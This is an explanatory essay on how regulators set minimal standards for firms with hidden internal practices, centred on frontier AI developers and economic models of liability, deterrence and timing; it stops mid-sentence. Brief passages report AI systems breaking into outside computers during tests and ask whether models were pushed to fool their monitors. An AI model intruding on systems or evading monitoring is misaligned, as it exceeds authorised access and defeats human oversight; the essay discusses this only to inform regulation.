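# How regulators set minimal standards for firms whose internal practices cannot be observed

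## Minimal standards and the practices regulators cannot see

A minimal standard is a legal baseline that every covered firm must meet. Governments set such standards for food, medicines, chemicals, nuclear power and workplaces, and most rely on checks, such as an inspector visiting a site, taking a sample or reading a gauge. Checking is much harder when a standard covers an unobserved practice, which is something a firm does internally that a regulator cannot see directly or easily infer from results. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, is the main current example.

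A frontier developer, a company that trains the most advanced AI models, may use a new model internally without selling it. Its engineers use the model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this differs from a public release. Staff may work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change experimental code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Customers and outside researchers have no access to the model, so they cannot test it or report problems. A government still has to decide what to require. It could make the company test the model before staff rely on it, limit what the model can access, or report on its use, or it could require nothing.

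Companies are already in this position. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources inside and around two frontier developers. Mills reported that both hold models far stronger than the ones they sell, and that many of their staff doubt the companies can release these models safely. Readers of the article cannot check how capable the models are or what the companies do to contain them, and according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mostly cannot either.

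### Hidden information and hidden action

The regulator does not know how risky the activity is, including what the model can do, how likely it is to act against instructions, and how much damage could follow. It also does not see how much care the firm takes, such as how many people review the model's work or whether anyone listens to an engineer who raises an alarm. Economists call the first problem hidden information and the second hidden action. Health insurers face both, because they cannot tell exactly how ill an applicant already is, and after selling the policy they cannot watch how the customer lives.

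Suppose a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident is *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the chance without any precautions and *c* is the share of that risk its precautions remove. Developer A has a dangerous model and takes great care (*d* = 20%, *c* = 0.95), while Developer B has a much less dangerous model and takes no precautions (*d* = 1%, *c* = 0). Both have a 1% chance of an accident each year. In most years neither has one, so a regulator who sees only the accident record cannot tell them apart. If A then drops its precautions to save money, its risk rises to 20%, but it will still have no accident in four years out of five.

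A regulator who could see only *d* would know to watch A, but not whether A had kept up its precautions. One who could see only *c* would see A taking extensive precautions and B taking none, and would probably target B, although the two run the same risk. A uniform rule wouldn't solve this either, because requiring both firms to remove 95% of the danger would impose a real expense on B while cutting its risk by less than one percentage point.

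All of this assumes that the firm knows *d*, and often it does not. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the most capable systems are the least understood because they are new, and that developers can anticipate the risks only to a limited extent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish. They note that experts disagree even about which properties should cause alarm.

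Requiring a firm to disclose everything it knows will not give the regulator the missing information if the firm lacks it too. Someone has to run tests to produce that information, and whether a firm runs them is itself a hidden action. For example, a developer that never tests for a dangerous ability can truthfully report that it has no evidence of one. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, observe that managers may leave a risk unexamined because examining it would cost the firm more than the firm would gain.

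### Rules before harm, liability after it

Laws can address hidden conduct through ex ante rules or ex post liability. Ex ante rules impose requirements before any harm has happened, such as a duty to test a model before staff use it. Ex post liability imposes payment or punishment after harm, such as damages that a court awards to victims.

Liability is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to observe a firm's routine practices. A firm that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take sensible precautions, and it can choose them using its own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's. A court examines the case after the harm has occurred and can order the disclosure of documents. But liability works only if the harm can be traced to the firm, the firm can pay, and money can compensate for the harm. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone sometimes fails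 to produce the right level of care.

Lawmakers can combine ex ante rules with ex post liability. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have set an ex ante rule requiring developers to submit safety plans in advance. It would also have created ex post liability by letting the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Minimal standards are mostly ex ante rules, and they come in four types.

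### Four types of standard

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by whether the regulator intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results appear.

A **prescribed technology** rule names a device to install or a step to take. A pollution rule, for example, can require factories to fit a particular control device. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a regulation that could require a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis hotline when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. The regulator has to know the right step in advance, which is hard in a field that changes monthly. Firms may also stop looking for better methods once they have complied. A factory that has bought the required equipment may never consider changing its process to produce less pollution.

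**Measured performance.** The rule sets a required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, an employer can meet a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical by ventilating, enclosing the process or switching chemicals. Coglianese and Crum's AI example is a car's AI-assisted braking system, which regulators can reasonably put through the same test as any other brakes. They doubt that the approach carries over to general-purpose models, which, unlike brakes, have an open-ended range of uses.

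A **management-based rule** requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, but does not prescribe the plan's content. American meat and poultry plants work under such a rule. Each plant maps its process, lists the hazards at every stage, and picks out the points where it can control them. It sets its own limit for each point, monitors it, corrects any breach and keeps records that inspectors can read. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a continuous risk-management process. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep looking for new ones once the system is on the market. Some planning rules are weaker. A Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to carry it out.

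A **disclosure rule** requires a firm to publish or report information but not to change its conduct. Examples include product labels and public reports of toxic emissions. The AI equivalent would be a legal duty to publish model cards, short documents that give basic facts about a model and its training data. Coglianese and Crum note that companies have so far issued these voluntarily. Coglianese and Lazer would not count disclosure as a separate type. Where its purpose is to change managers' behaviour, they treat it as an elementary management-based rule. The separate label is still useful because a firm can comply fully with a disclosure rule without changing what it does.

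Actual laws mix these types. The AI Act also bans some uses and sets requirements for training data. But the types differ a good deal in what a regulator must be able to observe to enforce them.

| Type of standard | What the regulator must observe | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed technology | Whether the device or step is in place and in use | Dangers that the device or step does not address |
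| Measured performance | The result, or a measure that closely tracks it | Rare disasters, which leave nothing to measure until they happen |
| Management-based rule | The plan, the records, and what staff do day to day | A good plan that staff ignore, or a poor plan that they follow |
| Disclosure rule | Whether the firm published, and whether the content is true | Omissions that no outsider knows to ask about |

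Regulators can sometimes measure a stand-in that is easier to observe. Coglianese and Lazer mention a plant's carbon dioxide emissions, which a regulator can estimate from its inputs without putting a detector in the chimney. Nobody has a comparably reliable stand-in for the danger of an AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine the most popular candidate, the amount of computation used in training, and find it a poor guide, partly because a model can perform much better when given more computing time to work on a question.

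Observations also become outdated. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. The company considers each change minor, so it doesn't reassess the model. By March the model may be substantially more capable than it was when assessed.

A legal power to demand documents helps less than it might seem to, because a regulator has to know that a model exists before asking for its test results. Kwon and Casper point out that nobody may have a reason to ask about a model used only inside the firm.

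### What outsiders can see at a frontier developer

Released models are the most visible part of the business because anyone can use them. Customers, academics, journalists and competitors all find faults in them, whether or not the company cooperates. But these outsiders use a version that has filters and has been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they learn much less about a version that staff use without those safeguards.

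Outsiders can also read what companies publish, including model cards, test reports and safety frameworks. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues find that such material rarely gives enough detail to support firm conclusions. Readers often cannot tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out bad results.

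Reported incidents are another source of information, but they depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into outside computers during tests. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. That may be slightly overstated, since the owner of a computer system can notice a break-in without help, but it is harder to trace the break-in to a model under test at another company.

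The internal use of models is mostly out of sight. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of questions that developers ought to answer, and it doubles as a map of what outsiders do not know:

- Which tasks do the models perform, and do they run without human steering for minutes or for days?
- What proportion of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?
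- Has anyone tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it?
- Which uses does the company prohibit, and who has access?

Governments have started to ask for some of this. But California's 2025 AI safety law, for example, requires firms to give the state summaries of their risk assessments, not the data behind them.

Outsiders also cannot see how well a company protects a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add to this list how the company handles secret algorithms and how it watches for sabotage by insiders. Testing a released model will not reveal these practices, because they are things the company does and not properties of the model. Some of the secrecy is justified, since a published description of the defences would help an attacker.

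A company can also run a safety test and never publish it, or its managers can override a warning from their own staff. These practices are harder to excuse. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a product can meet its launch date. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model was released after such a dispute. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses, meaning harms that almost happened, and cases where internal safety procedures failed or staff did not use them. At present, most such facts become public only if an employee discloses them.

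Regulators can have more access to firms' internal practices, as they do in some other industries. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time, and with medicines, where companies must give the regulator their trial plans before testing begins. Access to AI companies still depends heavily on their consent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to a commentary in Tech Policy Press. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

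Better access would allow verification, in which someone the firm does not control checks its claims. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They judged in January 2026 that the upper two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. For now, even a government with the legal power to inspect firms could only partly check the conduct it sets standards for.

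Whether it should set them anyway depends on three questions:

1. When do minimal standards make firms safer, if the regulator cannot fully check compliance?
2. Do public pressure and the fear of catastrophe lead firms to take the same precautions without a legal requirement?
3. Should a government act early, and risk writing a bad rule, or wait for evidence, and risk serious harm in the meantime?

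## Economic models of rules that are hard to check

A minimal standard can improve conduct that regulators seldom see, but only if firms are taking less care than they should and breaking the standard costs them more than complying with it. Whether firms take too little care depends largely on how well liability already works.

### Why catastrophic harm weakens liability

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether a society should control a danger through liability or through rules:

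- Who knows more about the risk. A homeowner felling a tree knows better than any agency whether it might hit the neighbour's garage, which favours liability.
- Whether the firm can pay for the full harm. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can cost more than the owner has.
- Whether the firm might escape a lawsuit. A patient's lung cancer may come from a workplace or from medical X-rays, and it may appear years after the exposure.
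- Administrative cost. Courts act only after someone suffers harm, while a government pays for inspections even in years when nothing goes wrong.

A companion paper by Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three factors into mathematics. Suppose a firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident would do harm *h*, society does best when the firm minimises

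*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A firm that faces only liability minimises a different sum. It expects a lawsuit with probability *q*, and it cannot pay more than its assets, *y*. It therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the two. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay in full, the two sums are identical, and liability alone produces the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm takes too little.

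When a disaster could cause far more harm than a firm can pay for, preventing it is worth much less to the firm than to society. Suppose a firm with $100 billion in assets has a product that could cause a $2 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $100 million to the firm, which can lose no more than its assets, so the firm will not pay for it. The firm would make the same choice if the disaster were ten times larger, because its own loss would still be $100 billion.

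A legal standard applies whether or not the firm is rich and whether or not anyone sues. But a regulator that cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them, and in Shavell's model the best one is the level that suits the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous firms spend too little.

Shavell worked through an example in which a firm's accident could do anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The best standard without liability requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. What happens when a government can use both tools depends on how much liability firms really face:

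| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Standard | $86.12 |

In the first case, the $70 standard affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. More dangerous firms already spend more than $70 because they fear being sued. In the last case, liability is so weak that no firm spends more than the standard requires, so adding liability makes no difference.

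Shavell's argument for a *low* standard relies on liability to make the more dangerous firms take more care than it requires. Liability cannot do this where the harm from an accident could far exceed a firm's assets. The best standard then rises to the level a government would choose if it could not rely on liability, which supports a demanding minimum for catastrophic risks.

Shavell also considered firms that misjudge the danger. If firms underestimate it, the best standard in one version of the example rises from $70 to $81. If they overestimate it, the best standard is zero, because their fear of liability already makes them careful enough. In both cases the regulator knows the true danger. The model does not cover situations in which nobody knows it, and frontier AI may be one of them.

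### Quality that buyers cannot judge

A second justification for minimum standards concerns buyers rather than accident victims. Leland's *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) studies markets where only sellers know the quality of what they sell. Buyers will pay only for average quality, so the best sellers may leave, which lowers the average and drives out more sellers.

A hypothetical market shows how a minimum standard can keep good sellers from leaving. It has equal numbers of good, middling and bad sellers, whose services are worth $100, $60 and $20 to a buyer. The sellers need at least $75, $45 and $10 to stay in business. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, $60, so the good sellers leave. The average then falls to $40 and the middling sellers leave too, so only the bad ones remain. A standard that excluded the bad sellers from the start would raise the average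 to $80, which is enough to keep both the good and the middling sellers in business.

Now suppose a law bans any service worth less than $60. The services of the two remaining groups are worth $80 on average, which is enough to keep both in business. Buyers and sellers together gain more than they did when only the bad sellers were left.

This works because the regulator can identify the bad sellers and keep them out. Leland's analysis assumes this, but the assumption often fails when the practice cannot be observed. If bad sellers can enter the market just by declaring that they meet the standard, buyers again pay $60 and the market collapses as before. In this example, the good sellers stay only if the regulator excludes about 82% of the bad ones.

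Leland found that standards raise welfare in some markets and not in others, even with perfect checking. He also found that an industry allowed to set its own standard is likely to set it too high, which keeps out competitors. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a standard may or may not be desirable, but rejected Leland's stronger claim that licensing always helps when suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, meaning roughly that better suppliers give up less by staying in the market.

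According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing. Under certification, buyers learn which sellers meet the standard but can still choose one that does not. Certification suits a customer who wants a cheaper haircut, but it does much less for people who never bought the product and would be hurt in an accident.

### The compliance condition

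Shavell assumes that a firm must meet the standard before it can operate. He remarks in a note that imperfect enforcement would not change the analysis in any essential way. That may be right for the broad comparison with liability, but a government still has to know how large a penalty it needs. A firm that cares only about money will comply if

probability of detection × penalty ≥ what it saves by skimping.

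The reasoning follows the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on deterrence, which Coglianese and Lazer also use in their analysis of management-based rules.

Suppose a developer could save $50 million a year by skimping on safety tests for the models its staff use. If the regulator has a 5% chance of finding out, the penalty must reach $1 billion to offset the savings, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If the chance is 50%, a penalty of $100 million is enough.

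| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a $50 million saving | Largest saving that a $1 million penalty can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion | $50,000 |
| 20% | $250 million | $200,000 |
| 50% | $100 million | $500,000 |
| 100% | $50 million | $1 million |

The last column shows the effect of capping fines at $1 million, the limit per violation in California's 2025 AI safety law. With 5% detection, the expected fine is at most $50,000, so the cap enforces only steps that cost less than that. Publishing a document or keeping a log of incidents might qualify, but a serious testing programme would cost far more.

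"Detection" has to include every step between the violation and the payment of a penalty. Someone must notice the violation, the regulator must prove it, and the penalty must survive any appeal. If each step succeeds half the time, the chance that a violation leads to a paid penalty is 12.5%.

Governments can raise either number, but very large penalties, like liability, are limited by what a firm can pay. Penalties have one advantage over damages, which is that they only have to outweigh what the firm saves, not match the harm. A firm that could never pay for a $2 trillion disaster may well be able to pay a $1 billion fine for skipping the tests.

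With a $1 million cap and a 5% chance of detection, the law provides $50,000 of the $50 million incentive that the developer needs. Suppose customers would also cancel $400 million of profitable business if they learned that the developer had skimped. The expected loss would then be 5% of $401 million, or about $20 million, which is still too little.

Either of two changes could close the gap. If staff who report violations had legal protection, and their reports raised detection to 12.5%, the expected loss would be just over $50 million. It would also be just over $50 million if detection stayed at 5% but skimping added $30 million a year to the damages the firm expected to pay after accidents.

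Customers cannot punish conduct they never hear about, so the threat of a damaged reputation is weak when a firm's practices are hidden. Staff reports make this and every other penalty more effective because they raise the chance of detection. Liability can work without such reports, since an accident can expose a firm that no inspector ever visited, but it is weakest for the largest harms.

A government that can impose only small penalties can still use them to enforce inexpensive steps that make larger violations easier to find, such as keeping records of test results, logging incidents and telling staff how to contact the regulator. Modest fines are enough to get firms to take these steps, and the records may later reveal violations that the fines alone could not have deterred. Researchers have separately used field experiments to test how much audits raise compliance.

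### When a rule should require a plan

Inspectors must also be able to recognise a violation. Coglianese and Lazer ask whether the government can measure the results it cares about at reasonable cost, and whether the firms in an industry are alike and use technology that changes slowly.

If results are easy to measure, the government can set a performance standard. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe a technology that suits most of them. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for a management-based rule, because firms know far more than the government about their own operations. Frontier AI fits this last case fairly well, since disasters are rare and developers' methods change quickly.

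A firm may have little reason to use its knowledge for the public's benefit. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that studying its operations will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will go ahead if the study costs less than that.

Now suppose that the law forces firms to carry out any useful measure they discover. The firm sees a further 10% chance of finding something that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. On average, the firm would now lose $100,000 from the study, not counting the cost of the study itself, so it doesn't do the study. A firm that has already done the study has a reason to hide the result. A rule that makes firms act on what they find must therefore also make them look, and must let the regulator see how they looked. The supports that Coglianese and Lazer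 list include punishment for falsified data, protection for whistleblowers and some independent measurement.

A rule that requires firms to plan but not to act can work if acting on what they find is profitable. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals rests on this idea. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified. This figure is self-reported, and the projects carried out may not have been the ones that mattered most.

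More often, firms lack a reason to plan or to follow through. Food processors, for example, do not want to poison their customers, but contaminated meat is hard to trace to a particular plant, so the plant does not bear the full cost of its mistakes. A frontier developer probably belongs in this group too, because carefully studying its model might delay a profitable launch.

The regulator then has to check both the plan and the practice. If it cannot judge the plan, the firm can write one that keeps its costs low and follow it. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it regulated, but government auditors reported in 2002 that these inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' safety plans.

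The wording of a rule also affects how easily inspectors can enforce it. Massachusetts asks firms for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find alternatives to toxic chemicals, which leaves an inspector little to enforce. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more detailed and lists the operating instructions a plant must write, such as those for start-up and emergency shutdown. An inspector can check these instructions, but each added detail removes some of the flexibility that made a management-based rule attractive.

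### Shifting effort to what inspectors check

Even an enforceable rule could make a firm less safe if it draws staff away from more valuable work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the theory behind this objection, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. The teachers may spend more time on the basic skills that the tests measure and less on curiosity or creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

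In their model, a reward for the measured task is worthwhile only if

*B*₁ > *B*₂ × *k*,

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. (They write *k* in terms of the worker's costs.)

Suppose an hour spent on tests that a regulator checks prevents $1,000 of expected harm, and an hour spent looking for unfamiliar dangers prevents $3,000. If a rule requires an extra hour of testing and the firm spends 12 fewer minutes searching as a result, the lost search time would have prevented $600 of harm, so the rule reduces expected harm by $400. If the firm spends 30 fewer minutes searching, the lost time would have prevented $1,500, so the rule increases expected harm by $500.

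In one version of the model, the best contract has no performance reward, even though one task can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A builder chasing the bonus might neglect workmanship that the homeowner cannot easily judge.

The objection is serious for AI, because the most important safety work may be the hardest to check. But it depends on *k*, and there is good reason to think *k* is often small. Unlike a single teacher with a fixed working day, a company can hire more people, although experienced safety researchers are scarce.

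Doing one kind of work may also make the other easier. A team that builds good systems for required tests can use them to investigate dangers that no regulator has listed. In that case *k* is negative, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports a stronger incentive for the measured work.

The objection also assumes that the firm was already doing valuable unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom, for example, assume that teachers teach some higher skills without extra pay. A rule cannot displace effort that a firm was never making, so the danger is greatest at firms that were already careful.

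Holmstrom and Milgrom's results suggest further ways to limit the damage. They find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. A developer could give required testing and open-ended research to separate teams, so that a reporting deadline does not interrupt the research. They also find that an employer that cannot measure the work it wants can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the work. A regulator that cannot measure the quality of a safety review could forbid a developer's staff to use a new model until the review is over, so that they are not tempted to cut the review short to use the model sooner.

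### Why competitors may tell a regulator less

Regulators often ask firms which dangers are real and which precautions would help. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, argue that a regulator can learn less when more firms compete.

In the model, a regulator must decide whether to approve an innovation that might be beneficial or harmful. Only the firms know which it is. One firm, the incumbent, already earns profits in the existing market. The others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves the innovation. After approval, the firm with the best product takes the whole market.

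An entrant with a winning product will recommend approval even if the innovation is bad for society, so the regulator learns little from its advice. The incumbent is more credible because it has something to lose. If it recommends approval, the innovation must be better than what exists now. But it recommends approval only if its own product would win, so when the incumbent opposes the innovation, the regulator cannot tell whether the innovation is harmful or a rival would have won.

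If all firms are equally likely to have the best product, the incumbent has it half the time against one rival and a tenth of the time against nine, so honest good news becomes rarer with each additional competitor. Callander and Li show that if a regulator is concerned mainly with avoiding harm, the chance that it approves the innovation falls towards zero as the number of firms grows.

FM radio is an example. In the 1930s the American company RCA, which profited from the existing AM networks, warned the regulator that FM would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator restricted FM, and the public waited more than a decade for the better technology.

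Callander and Li offer three partial remedies. A government could delay competition for the new product, so the incumbent has more to gain from approval. It could increase competition in the existing market, which makes the incumbent's information less important. Or it could allow a firm that would benefit to take over the incumbent.

The model applies to innovations that are hard to reverse, and Callander and Li name advanced AI as one. Its conclusion depends on their assumption that firms stay silent when they have nothing to gain from speaking. They acknowledge that their game also has equilibria in which every firm tells the truth, but they consider those less realistic.

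The model also assumes that firms can make only claims that the regulator cannot verify, so it does not apply where a firm can provide hard evidence. This strengthens the case for verification, because a regulator that can run its own tests on a developer's model, or examine the developer's original data, has less need to work out whose advice to trust.

### Penalties that depend on testing before launch

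Hard evidence about a risk exists only if a firm collects it, and a firm may prefer not to know. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, study how penalties could give firms a reason to find out. They begin with a 2019 California judgment that made the paint company Sherwin-Williams pay hundreds of millions of dollars over lead paint. The case concerned damage from the decades before the 1978 ban and depended on whether paint makers had known of the danger. Poggi and Strulovici point out that a court may find it easier to establish how thoroughly a firm investigated a risk than what the firm believed.

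In one model, a firm starts with a belief about how dangerous its product is. It can pay for tests that gradually reveal the actual danger, and then it either launches the product or abandons it. The regulator can penalize the firm only if the product causes damage, and the law caps the penalty below the full harm.

In an invented example, a product would bring the firm $2 billion in profit and society $2 billion in benefits. If the product turned out to be dangerous, it would do $50 billion of harm, of which the firm would pay at most $5 billion. Without further tests, the firm would launch if it put the chance of danger below 40%, but the launch would benefit society on average only if that chance were below 4%.

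Poggi and Strulovici prove that a firm facing the maximum penalty after every accident still tests too little before launching. A penalty that shrinks as the firm's evidence of safety gets stronger can give it a reason to keep testing when it would otherwise have stopped. For example, after an accident, a firm that launched on thin evidence might pay the full $5 billion, while one that had tested thoroughly might pay $2 billion. Firms that begin with stronger suspicions that their product is unsafe also test more before launching, and the regulator does not have to ask about those suspicions in advance.

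The scheme still works only if the damage can be traced to the firm, and it comes too late for an irreparable disaster. It also assumes that after an accident the regulator can see how strong the firm's evidence was. A real firm could delete a bad result or rerun the tests until it got a good one. An ex ante rule that makes firms register tests before running them and keep all the results would make this harder, and complying would probably cost firms so little that a modest penalty would be enough to enforce it.

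### Insurers as private inspectors

Some scholars would leave part of the checking to insurers, which lose money when the firms they cover have accidents. The usual worry is moral hazard, where people take less care once someone else will pay for their mistakes. Trout (2025) examines when insurers make firms safer despite moral hazard in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

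An insurer can charge careless firms more and leave them to pay part of each loss. It can also make inspections a condition of cover, or refuse to insure a firm. If a developer cannot legally operate without insurance, these conditions work much like a minimal standard enforced by an insurer with a financial reason to inspect closely. Insurers can also change the conditions faster than legislators can change the law.

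Trout expects the benefits to be greatest for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the firm's customers, because markets do little to discourage these. He argues that frontier AI companies are likely to take too little care because they are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and their rivals also benefit from any safety research they pay for.

Sceptics, including the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, have collected cases where insurers failed to reduce harm. Some set prices too low to win customers. Others encouraged clients to comply only superficially, or to hide information that might be used against them in court. Trout takes these failures seriously and does not expect an ordinary insurance market to reduce harm enough. He proposes a legal mandate limited to catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer covering the few major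 developers. Ideally, its policyholders would own this insurer together, as a mutual, so each developer would have a reason to care about the others' safety. The mandate would also bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

The size of the policy matters as much as its design, because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount it has promised to pay. In the earlier example, a $200 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society would gain ten times what the precaution cost, but it was worth only $100 million to the firm. A $10 billion policy would add $10 million a year in avoided claims, so the policy would have to cover $100 billion before the firm and its insurer together had enough reason to pay for the precaution.

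## Acting early or waiting for evidence: models and arguments

The evidence dilemma is the choice between risking a bad rule now and risking serious harm while waiting for evidence. Hidden practices make it worse, because a regulator that cannot see what firms do may learn little even from years of waiting.

### The option value of waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out what a decision-maker gains by delaying a choice that is hard to reverse. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to the natural environment, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

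In an invented example, a dam would be worth $100 million but would flood a valley. The valley is worth either $20 million or $160 million to future generations, with equal odds, so its average value is $90 million. Building now therefore gains $10 million on average.

Suppose a few years of study would reveal the valley's true value. A government that waits will build only if that value is $20 million, so it gains $80 million half the time, or $40 million on average. Waiting is therefore worth $30 million more than building now, minus the cost of getting the dam late.

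The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this gain "quasi-option value". It exists only if the decision-maker is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more, so waiting brings no gain if nobody studies the valley.

This reasoning can support early regulation, though people often use it to argue that governments should hold off. In the example, the irreversible step is building the dam, so the argument for waiting is a reason to protect the valley in the meantime. Likewise, if a new technology could do permanent damage, restricting it may be the choice that keeps options open.

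A rule can be hard to reverse too. The OECD notes that lost benefits and the costs of a policy may both be permanent. For example, lifting a ban on a useful drug does not help patients who died while it was banned. Firms that have paid to comply may also defend a bad rule because it keeps out competitors. So option value can favour either acting early or waiting, depending on which mistake would be harder to undo.

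### An invented calculation

Suppose a government can impose a minimal standard now, or wait a few years until it learns whether a technology is dangerous. Acting now is better if

*q* × *h* × *e* × *L* + *i* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *K*.

The left side is what the early rule gains:

- *q* is the chance that the technology is dangerous.
- *h* is the chance of a disaster during the wait if it is.
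- *e* is the share of that chance that the rule removes.
- *L* is the loss from a disaster.
- *i* is the value of the evidence that the rule produces.

The right side is what the rule costs:

- *c* is its cost during the wait.
- *s* is the chance that the rule stays in force even though the technology proves safe.
- *K* is the further cost if it does.

The numbers in this example are invented, and dollar amounts are in billions. Let *q* = 0.1, *h* = 0.3, *e* = 0.5, *L* = 400, *c* = 4, *s* = 0.2 and *K* = 20. The expected harm avoided is $6 billion (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 400), and the expected cost is $7.6 billion (4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 20). Acting early therefore pays only if the evidence is worth more than $1.6 billion.

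Whether to act early depends a good deal on the size of the disaster and how hard the rule is to repeal. The table gives the threshold the evidence must exceed before acting early is better than waiting.

| Loss from a disaster | A needless rule is always repealed (*s* = 0) | It survives one time in five (*s* = 0.2) | It survives half the time (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
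| 400 | Pays without evidence | 1.6 | 7 |
| 800 | Pays without evidence | Pays without evidence | 1 |

A sunset clause can lower *s* by ending a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. If a clause cut *s* from 0.2 to 0.05, the cost in the main example would fall to 4.9, and acting early would be better than waiting even if the rule produced no evidence.

A government that cannot check compliance has a weaker case for acting early, unless the rule itself makes firms' conduct easier to see. If firms mostly ignore the standard and *e* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rule avoids only 1.2 of expected harm, and its evidence must be worth more than 6.4. A rule that firms ignore also costs them less, so this somewhat overstates the difference.

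Evidence is valuable because it improves later decisions. Suppose the government would have a 50% chance of recognising a real danger by the end of the wait without the rule's records, and a 70% chance with them. Suppose also that failing to recognise the danger leaves a 30% chance of the same $400 billion disaster. The evidence is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × $400 billion = $2.4 billion, which is enough to justify the rule.

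That last step drops the original calculation's assumption that the government learns the truth by waiting. In much of the economic literature on timing, the conclusions depend on whether it does.

### When time brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back, and it does more damage the more capable it has become.

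In the model, nobody knows at first whether a technology will cause a disaster. Each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In the numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous at the start, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

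In that example, society should let an industry switch only if

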